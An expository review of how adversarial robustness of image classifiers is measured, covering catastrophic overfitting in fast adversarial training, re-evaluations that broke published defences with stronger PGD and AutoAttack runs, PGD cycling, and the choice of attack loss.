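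There are probably other causes as well. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a small MNIST network and could compute its exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.4, which was 52.40%. Ordinary PGD with five random starts gave an estimate of 54.96%. Their corrections lowered this to 54.09%, so the attack still missed adversarial examples for 1.69% of the images.

### Training against a one-step attack

During adversarial training, robustness lowers the loss on attacked images, but so does any change that makes the training attack fail. A single FGSM step produces only one perturbed version of each image at a time, so the network can learn to classify only that version correctly.

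FGSM training had a poor reputation for this reason until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that a random starting point could make it work. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 45% robust accuracy against PGD with 50 iterations and ten restarts at a bound of 8/255.

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
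| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues called this failure, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, catastrophic overfitting. When training avoids it, the model can be truly robust. On MNIST, they proved that a small FGSM-trained network was robust on 96.8% of the images at a bound of 0.1, compared with 96.7% for one trained with PGD.

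Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random point within the allowed region. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Within an epoch, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. FGSM relies on the gradient staying the same out to the edge of the allowed region, and it no longer did.

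Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but forcing every perturbation into a corner of the allowed region. The network was just as robust, at 50.64% against 50.48% without this constraint. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, so the linear approximation of the loss is more accurate. FGSM training without a random start, using a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255, did almost as well as the random-start version (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping).

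A random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest bound at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed at larger bounds. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse with GradAlign, a penalty on poorly aligned gradients, but training with it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

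### Catastrophic overfitting in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the fixed size of the training step. They took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and moved images by different amounts along the FGSM direction. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly near the end of the training step, but it still made errors closer to the original image. PGD can stop in that closer region, which a full FGSM step skips.

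*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) follows the collapse batch by batch. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also moved gradually from a running average of the network's weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Between the two, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. The training loss therefore gave the optimiser almost no signal to return to the robust weights.

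After the collapse, robust accuracy under a three-step PGD attack was 86%, higher than before, even though ten steps broke the model. The attack's short reach cannot explain the rise, because three steps of 2/255 covered only 6/255 before the collapse too. Pan argues that the network has become so confident that the loss is nearly flat around each image, so few-step attacks stall while longer ones still find the boundary. Pan calls the mathematical part of this argument a sketch. It also doesn't fully fit the account by Teymourian and colleagues, because three small steps should easily find a pocket of errors at 2/255. The two teams trained their networks differently, which may explain the mismatch.

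*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. This describes the loss more than it explains it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. The comparison could explain why accuracy under FGSM sometimes exceeds accuracy on unaltered images. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label.

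The practical fixes have improved, but none is a complete solution. Teymourian and colleagues vary the size of the training step according to how curved the loss is. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, their method reached 35.54% robust accuracy, while two earlier fixes, N-FGSM and AAER, reached only 1.90% and 1.89%. Both earlier fixes had worked reasonably well on ImageNet-100, where N-FGSM reached 15.52% and AAER 17.18%, compared with 18.56% for the new method.

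To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops more than eight points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with Pan's training method collapsed without these resets, and none of four did with them, but Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also fail for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. In one other run, the network lost its robustness on the test set while its ten-step PGD accuracy on the validation images stayed high, so the drop would not have triggered a reset.

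*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods under identical conditions. It measured robustness with PGD and with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks.

| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| LIET (one step) | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
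| SSAT (one step) | 51.46% | 38.33% | 2,121 s |
| ELLE (one step) | 47.19% | 32.46% | 2,943 s |

One-step training can now work well. LIET, for example, trains models that are nearly as robust as those from multi-step training, in little more than a third of the time. But 50-step PGD wrongly ranks LIET above multi-step training and overstates SSAT's robustness by at least 13 points.

ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which Pan and Yao take as a sign of catastrophic overfitting. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with one run overfitting in this way and the other two not. Assuming those two runs had about equal accuracy, the overfitted run's accuracy would have been about 47% after ten PGD steps, 42% after 20 and 37% after 50, but only 3% under AutoAttack. If this reconstruction is right, 50 steps of PGD missed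 adversarial examples for about a third of the images in that run, a larger error than ELLE's average shows.

### How many steps should the training attack use?

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of attack steps and tested them all with the same strong set of attacks at 8/255. They repeated the experiment with extra unlabelled images in the training data.

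| Training steps | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Gowal and colleagues write that, without the extra images, increasing the training attack from four steps to eight added 2.59 percentage points, from eight to ten another 0.75, and from ten to 16 another 0.51. Their table gives 2.14 for the first gain but matches the other two. Either way, the gain per added step shrinks quickly, while the computation needed for the attack grows in proportion to the number of steps.

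The last gain is also uncertain because the ten-step figure is an average over ten networks, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, while the 16-step figure comes from the better of two networks, chosen using validation images. The one-step network probably avoided a score near zero because Gowal and colleagues kept the weights from the point in training with the best validation robustness. Its low accuracy without an attack is similar to that of the early-stopped networks in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

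Gowal and colleagues trained with ten attack steps by default and warn that training with fewer than seven often masks gradients unless the developer takes special care. Masking can still occur with more steps. One of their largest networks, trained with ten steps and a modified loss called MART, kept 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

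## Which published robustness claims fell when attacks ran longer?

In 2018, adversarial logit pairing held the record for accuracy under white-box attack on ImageNet. Within months, other researchers cut a released model's accuracy almost to zero by running ordinary PGD for many more steps. Later robustness claims fell in similar ways, but the re-evaluators usually changed several settings at once, so the step count often explains only part of the drop.

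### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a penalty to adversarial training that grows with the difference between an image's logits and those of its attacked version. Logits are the class scores a network converts to probabilities. The researchers ran several attacks at ε = 16/255, each aiming for a particular wrong class, and reported the lowest accuracy. An InceptionV3 classifier kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. A ResNet-101 kept 30.2%.

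These attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, while crossing the whole allowed range takes 16 such steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. When they raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, accuracy dropped significantly, though they don't say by how much. They then ran their own PGD attack until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. The model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and put 98.6% in the class the attacker had chosen. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

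At this bound, the attack reduced accuracy to roughly zero on both the defended model and an undefended network. It took more steps to converge on the defended model, whose loss surface was bumpier.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% is therefore between two different networks. The first figure is for an InceptionV3, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. The one test that changed only the step count, from 20 to 100, has no published accuracy.

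In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked another released model, which Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With ten steps of 2/255, the most that the original paper had used, the model kept 31.8% accuracy, close to the published ImageNet figures. Accuracy fell to 10.0% with 400 steps of 4/255, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts of that attack. The unreleased models may have been more robust.

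### Step count, step size and restarts

Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two cheaper methods that need no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, they reported 86.4% accuracy for logit squeezing under 40-step PGD, not far below the 93.2% for adversarial training. They did not release these networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own and attacked each one in three ways:

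- **MNIST (ε = 76.5/255, or 0.3):** one run of 40 steps of 2.55/255, one run of 200 steps of 50/255, and 10,000 runs with the second group of settings.
- **CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (ε = 16/255):** one run of 10 steps of 2/255, one run of 400 steps of 4/255, and 100 runs with the second group of settings.

The attacks on Tiny ImageNet aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, while the others accepted any wrong class.

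| Network | No attack | Short run | Long run, larger steps | Many long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 98.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
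| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | | |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Clean logit pairing | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
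| Released logit pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

On MNIST, the longer run lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing by 31.6 percentage points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The longer run also took steps about 20 times as large, so the step count alone doesn't explain the first drop. The short run could move a pixel value by at most 102 brightness levels, while the allowed range is 153 levels wide. Four of the larger steps were enough to cross that range. Mosbach and colleagues also varied step size and iteration count separately, and found that the default combination gave a weaker attack than larger steps with more iterations.

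The restarts mattered because, for some images, very few starting points led to a high loss. Mosbach and colleagues showed this by plotting the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. Their attack used two million iterations per image, 50,000 times as many as the short run. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network by only 7.2 points, to 88.0%. That is close to the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues measured on their own MNIST network with 2,000 iterations per image.

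On CIFAR-10, the restarts had a much smaller effect. The longer run with larger steps lowered logit squeezing's accuracy by 20.0 points, and the restarts lowered it by 5.3. After the short run, logit squeezing had the highest accuracy of the eight networks that Mosbach and colleagues tested on this dataset. After the longer run and the restarts, only clean logit pairing and the undefended network had lower accuracy.

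The measured accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also fell by more than half, from 16.0% to 6.7%. The bound was twice the usual 8/255, so ten steps of 2/255 were too few to cross the allowed range. A steep fall can therefore result from a poor first attack and doesn't necessarily mean that the defence is worthless.

Adversarial logit pairing still raised accuracy under attack when Mosbach and colleagues trained a Tiny ImageNet network on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, as Kannan and colleagues had recommended. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 13.5% with logit pairing and 9.4% without it. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues attacked had been trained on clean examples only, so its 0.6% accuracy may understate the robustness of the recommended version. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining benefit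 was real robustness or the effect of a distorted loss surface that still hindered their attack.

### An ensemble attacked with ten iterations

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. The original attacks on one of them, an ensemble of networks trained to give diverse predictions, were plainly too short. This defence appeared earlier as ADP in the comparison by Dong and colleagues. Its developers used PGD and two similar attacks with ten iterations and a step size of ε/10, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01.

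Two of the published results made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. At ε = 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% versus 27.8%). The basic iterative method also tended to be a stronger attack than PGD, probably because ten steps of ε/10 are just enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the original image, where the basic iterative method starts, but not always from PGD's random starting point.

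Tramèr and colleagues took the released networks and evaluation code and changed the PGD settings one at a time, keeping each change when they made the next:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 iterations, steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs of 250 iterations | 7% |

Going beyond 250 iterations made no difference. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a clearly misclassified image and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Twenty steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack on the remaining images reduced accuracy to zero.

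Few re-evaluations separate the effects of each change this well. The larger step size accounts for 22 of the 48 points, the extra iterations for 16, and the restarts and second attack for the remaining 10. But this split depends on the order in which the changes were added. Larger steps and extra iterations both help an attack that can barely reach the edge of the allowed perturbation, so if Tramèr and colleagues had added the iterations first, the iterations would probably have accounted for some of the 22 points.

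The result also casts doubt on the 12.2% accuracy that Dong and colleagues measured for ADP after 20 iterations. Their bound of 8/255 is about three times as large as 0.01, so it allows every perturbation that the smaller bound allows. If the two teams' networks were similar, the true accuracy at 8/255 was also about zero.

EMPIR, another of the thirteen defences, combines three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 attack iterations at ε = 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 1.5% with 100 iterations at the much smaller bound of 0.031, but they also replaced the loss with one based on the average of the three networks' predictions. The two results therefore don't show how much of the drop came from the extra iterations.

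### A multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It makes a prediction from each of several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores and then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that a single overconfident layer cannot decide the answer.

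They reported that the new model, without any adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Attacks on the new model also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

The reported figures came from the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at its default settings, which run each gradient attack for 100 steps. The CIFAR-10 result comes from only 128 images. For CIFAR-100, the paper's results table also lists accuracy under each of the two component attacks. The lower figure is 37.32%, well below the main reported result of 48.16%. The gap probably arises because a randomised model can misclassify an image during the attack but classify it correctly when tested again.

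Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single models with the official code because the strongest ones were again unreleased. They first tested the original attack on a classifier altered so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found an adversarial example only 60% of the time. They then attacked the defence itself, using 100 images from each dataset. In the table, each attack from the third row on builds on the one above it.

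| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Different loss, more draws and up to 400 steps | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that plain PGD did better than AutoAttack. They think running it for 500 steps made PGD more effective against the model's randomness, since a long run can help when each gradient is noisy. The number of steps accounts for at most 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on CIFAR-100, because the two attacks also choose their step sizes differently.

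On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop in robustness came from attacking a copy of the defence that averages the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax. The copy's gradients were much more useful, and the perturbations they produced also worked on the full defence.

A separate attack gives a better estimate of the effect of more steps alone. Zhang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, also on the copy without CrossMax, and averaged each gradient over 100 draws. Raising the number of steps from the default 100 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 15.3% to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.0% to 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Both changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so 100 steps were nearly enough once the gradients were averaged.

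Re-evaluations can be wrong too. In an earlier version of their re-evaluation, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr ran the attack in several stages and measured the bound in each stage from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a pixel value could have moved by up to k · 8/255, and some perturbations were ten times too large. Fort discovered the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program.

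### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification cleans an image before classification using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The method first adds enough noise to mask the attacker's perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes both. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the robust accuracy originally claimed for DiffPure, the best-known version, as 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

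Computing the exact gradient requires differentiating through dozens of denoising steps, and storing the intermediate results takes too much memory. The original DiffPure evaluation therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient with a numerical solver and is only as accurate as that solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead computed gradients through a denoising process with fewer steps. Under PGD, this change lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. For another purifier, GDMP, accuracy fell from 75.59% with BPDA to 24.06%.

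*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) went back to exact gradients, using gradient checkpointing to save memory by recomputing intermediate results when needed. Chen and colleagues had done the same in 2023, but Li and colleagues argue that the 2023 attack used too few iterations or too few random draws per iteration. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
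|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method (original evaluation) | 71.29% |
| Shortened denoising process (Lee and Kim) | 51.13% |
| Exact gradients (Chen and colleagues) | 53.52% |
| Exact gradients, 200 iterations, 20 draws | 45.83% |
| Exact gradients, 200 iterations, 40 draws | 45.64% |
| Exact gradients, 400 iterations, 20 draws | 46.16% |

Most of the fall comes from better gradients. The larger attack budget may explain the 7.7-point gap between Chen and colleagues' result and the first result with 200 iterations, but it isn't clear whether the extra iterations or the extra draws made the difference. Doubling either one again had no visible effect.

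The 200-iteration attack with 20 draws already took a great deal of compute. With 100 denoising steps in the purifier, Li and colleagues had to run the diffusion model 400,000 times for each image.

Like *ADBM*, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reported a lower figure for DiffPure. It used exact gradients and ten draws per iteration, and measured 55.96% accuracy. For GDMP, accuracy fell from a claimed 90.10% to 40.97%.

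Even 46% may be too high, because a purifier gives a slightly different result each time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, criticise evaluations that purify each attacked image only once. An attacker can often submit the same image again, and each attempt raises the overall chance of success, much as each restart does. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the defence collapses once an evaluation accounts for repeated attempts and uses accurate gradients.

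An attack that moves in a better direction can also need fewer iterations. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all random draws can leave an attack without a useful direction. Their alternative, *DiffHammer* (2024), is effective within 10 to 30 iterations. This suggests that the earlier attacks used 200 iterations partly because they were inefficient.

Randomness makes it hard to measure even the accuracy after a given number of steps. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion purifier's accuracy kept fluctuating in the second half of a 100-iteration PGD attack at 8/255, with an average of 28.1% and a minimum of 21.9%. The estimated worst-case robustness was 14.1%. The attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 images. An earlier attack left this defence with 42.15% accuracy, but it used half the perturbation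 bound, so the difference doesn't show the effect of the extra iterations.

The computation that long attacks require still shapes how researchers test new purifiers. *NADD* (2026) follows the protocol from Lee and Kim's paper, which uses 200 PGD iterations on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found a plateau at 200 iterations on CIFAR-10, but this does not show that 20 are enough on ImageNet's larger images.

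In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers that protect an AI agent choosing products on web-shop pages. Their strongest attack started from a perturbation computed against the unprotected agent and ran for 60 iterations on the complete system, including the purifier. They continued the attack to 180 iterations to check whether it had converged by iteration 60.

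## If more iterations change nothing, is the robustness real?

Researchers who propose a defence often attack it with 100 steps of PGD and then with 1,000. If accuracy hardly changes, they take this as evidence that the robustness is real. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) reported such a test in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*. Their defence adds random noise to the features inside the network and classifies each image 100 times. It predicts the most common class, or rejects the image if that class came up fewer than 33 times.

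On CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, accuracy without rejection was 54.61% after 100 steps, 54.55% after 1,000, and 54.57% after ten restarts of 100 steps. Addepalli and colleagues conclude from the longer run that accuracy has levelled off, which is correct for PGD. They also conclude from the restarts that the defence does not mask gradients, but this does not follow, because the restarts repeat the same attack with the same loss.

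They also ran a stronger test on 1,000 of the images, using an ensemble of six attacks that included PGD. Without rejection, accuracy fell from 53.3% under PGD to 50.4% under the ensemble, but among the images that the system accepted, it fell from 67.4% to 55.4%. Most of the extra errors came from images that the system had rejected after PGD. The other attacks changed these images further, until the system accepted them with a wrong label.

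Running PGD for longer did not reveal this. On the full test set, accuracy among accepted images was 67.89% after 100 steps and 67.88% after 1,000. Addepalli and colleagues also made other checks. For example, accuracy fell to zero as the bound grew, which makes severe gradient masking unlikely, but the accuracy at their plateau was still about 12 points too high.

A plateau can overstate robustness by much more than that. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues with six versions of PGD and with their own Auto-PGD. Each attack used 100 iterations, five restarts and the usual cross-entropy loss, and all seven left accuracy between 85.6% and 86.2%. With a loss based on the difference between class scores, the same attacks each left accuracy below 2%, and the AutoAttack ensemble left 0%.

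On another network, by Atzmon and colleagues, all seven cross-entropy attacks left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu found that the gap between this network's two highest class scores is typically in the thousands. The cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero at much smaller gaps, so the seven attacks hardly moved the inputs and all gave the same result.

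### When PGD repeats itself

PGD can also get stuck repeating the same perturbations. In a plain run, the model, image, loss and step size stay fixed, so the next perturbation depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to a perturbation it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps indefinitely. Doldo and colleagues call this a cycle. The model has already classified every image in the cycle correctly, so further iterations can't succeed. This argument assumes that the model is deterministic and that the attack doesn't use momentum, which would make each step depend on earlier ones too.

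A failed run must eventually repeat itself. If the attack starts at the original image and takes steps of ε/4, each pixel value can change by only nine possible amounts, from −ε to +ε, so the number of possible perturbations is finite. That number is enormous, but real runs usually repeat much sooner than this argument guarantees.

Doldo and colleagues illustrate the reason with two pixel values, for which the allowed region is a square. Suppose the nearest adversarial example lies just outside one side of the square. The gradient points towards it, but a signed step moves both values by the full step size. The projection cancels the movement out of the square, but not the movement along the side, which overshoots. The next step overshoots in the opposite direction, so the attack alternates between two points.

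In one such cycle on a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients settled at about 0.7, so about 85% of the signs stayed the same at each step and 15% flipped. The values whose gradient signs stayed constant must already have been at the edge of the allowed range, because otherwise they would have kept moving and the perturbation would not have repeated.

Doldo and colleagues add two checks to each iteration. If the label has changed, the attack stops and counts as a success. If the current perturbation matches an earlier one, the attack is in a cycle, so it stops and counts as a failure. The program stores a hash of each perturbation, a short number computed from it, instead of the perturbation itself.

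They tested this rule on the same twelve defended models, where successful attacks had taken a median of two or three steps, again with a limit of 1,000 iterations per image.

| Models | Iterations saved | Median iterations on images that PGD never fooled |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, four models | 90–92% | 72–88 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 42% | 578 |
| CIFAR-10, two models | 95–96% | 33–40 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues' model | 46% | 442 |
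| CIFAR-100, two models | 96% | 34–37 |
| CIFAR-100, two other models | under 2% | 1,000 |

The rule did not change the measured accuracy of any model. It cut total iterations from 29.1 million to 2.7 million for ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet. Running times generally fell by about as much as the iteration counts. On the two CIFAR-100 models where the attack rarely cycled, the extra checks made it up to 2% slower.

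These figures show why comparing 100 iterations with 1,000 can reveal little about robustness. On eight of the twelve models, PGD had started to repeat itself within 100 iterations on at least half of the images where it never fooled the model. For those images, the remaining 900 or so iterations only revisit old points, so the two runs must agree whether or not the model is robust on them.

Doldo and colleagues observe that PGD often cycles when an image is robust, but it can also cycle when an image is not. A cycle proves only that one run, with one starting point, step size and loss, will never succeed. The gap between 1,000-step PGD and RobustBench's ensemble gives a sense of how much PGD missed. It was up to seven percentage points on CIFAR-100, at most three on CIFAR-10, and at most one on every ImageNet model except one.

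The CIFAR-100 models' accuracy under PGD was 39–48%, so an error of seven points would mean that about one in six of the images counted as robust was not. Doldo and colleagues suggest that fixed-step PGD may give tighter estimates on larger images. However, the ImageNet tests also used half the perturbation bound and different networks, so image size may not be the reason.

### Changing the loss

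An attack that has stopped making progress may need a different loss. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy by using the class scores directly. It subtracts the correct class's score from the highest wrong one:

CW = max(zᵢ for i ≠ y) − z_y

Here z_y is the score of the correct class. The loss becomes positive as soon as a wrong class takes the lead. Its size still depends on the scale of the scores, however, so extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the CW loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

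DLR = (max(zᵢ for i ≠ y) − z_y) / (z₁ − z₃)

For example, if the correct class has a score of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 5, the DLR loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks. The table gives average accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, both with 100 iterations and five restarts.

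| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9. The effect of changing the loss varied widely between networks. With fixed-step PGD, the networks by Pang and Atzmon account for about two thirds of the drop from cross-entropy to CW. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy lowered accuracy by about one point more than CW. An evaluator should therefore try several losses instead of replacing one with another.

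Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy but rescaled the scores at every iteration to keep the gap between the top two at about 1. They treated the scaling factor as a constant when computing the gradient. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10. The first four columns of accuracy figures come from PGD with 100 iterations, momentum and a shrinking step size. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on RobustBench, which comes from ensembles that Yu and Xu say use 4,900 iterations or more.

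| Network | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | Long ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

On these four networks, 100 iterations with the rescaled loss brought accuracy within 0.4 points of the accuracy under ensembles that used about fifty times as many iterations. The method did less well on MNIST, where it left Atzmon and colleagues' network with 94.67% accuracy, compared with 90.85% under the ensembles.

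Yu and Xu attribute the improvement to smaller floating-point errors. This is convincing for the network by Atzmon and colleagues, where the ordinary gradient is zero, but less so for TRADES, whose top two scores are less than 10 apart. When Yu and Xu attacked TRADES in double precision, which makes rounding errors far smaller, accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. It should have fallen if rounding had been the main problem. Rescaling may instead help by changing how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which would point the attack in a more useful direction.

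### Auto-PGD and the dispute over its strength

Auto-PGD checks its progress at fixed points in the attack budget. With 100 iterations, the checks come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, the attack returns to the best point it has found and searches more closely around it.

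The attack also has momentum. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, so visiting the same point twice does not trap it in a cycle. The schedule depends on the total budget, so a longer run is a different search from the beginning rather than a continuation of the shorter one. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the first check comes after 220, so the attack takes large steps for ten times as long as in a run of 100.

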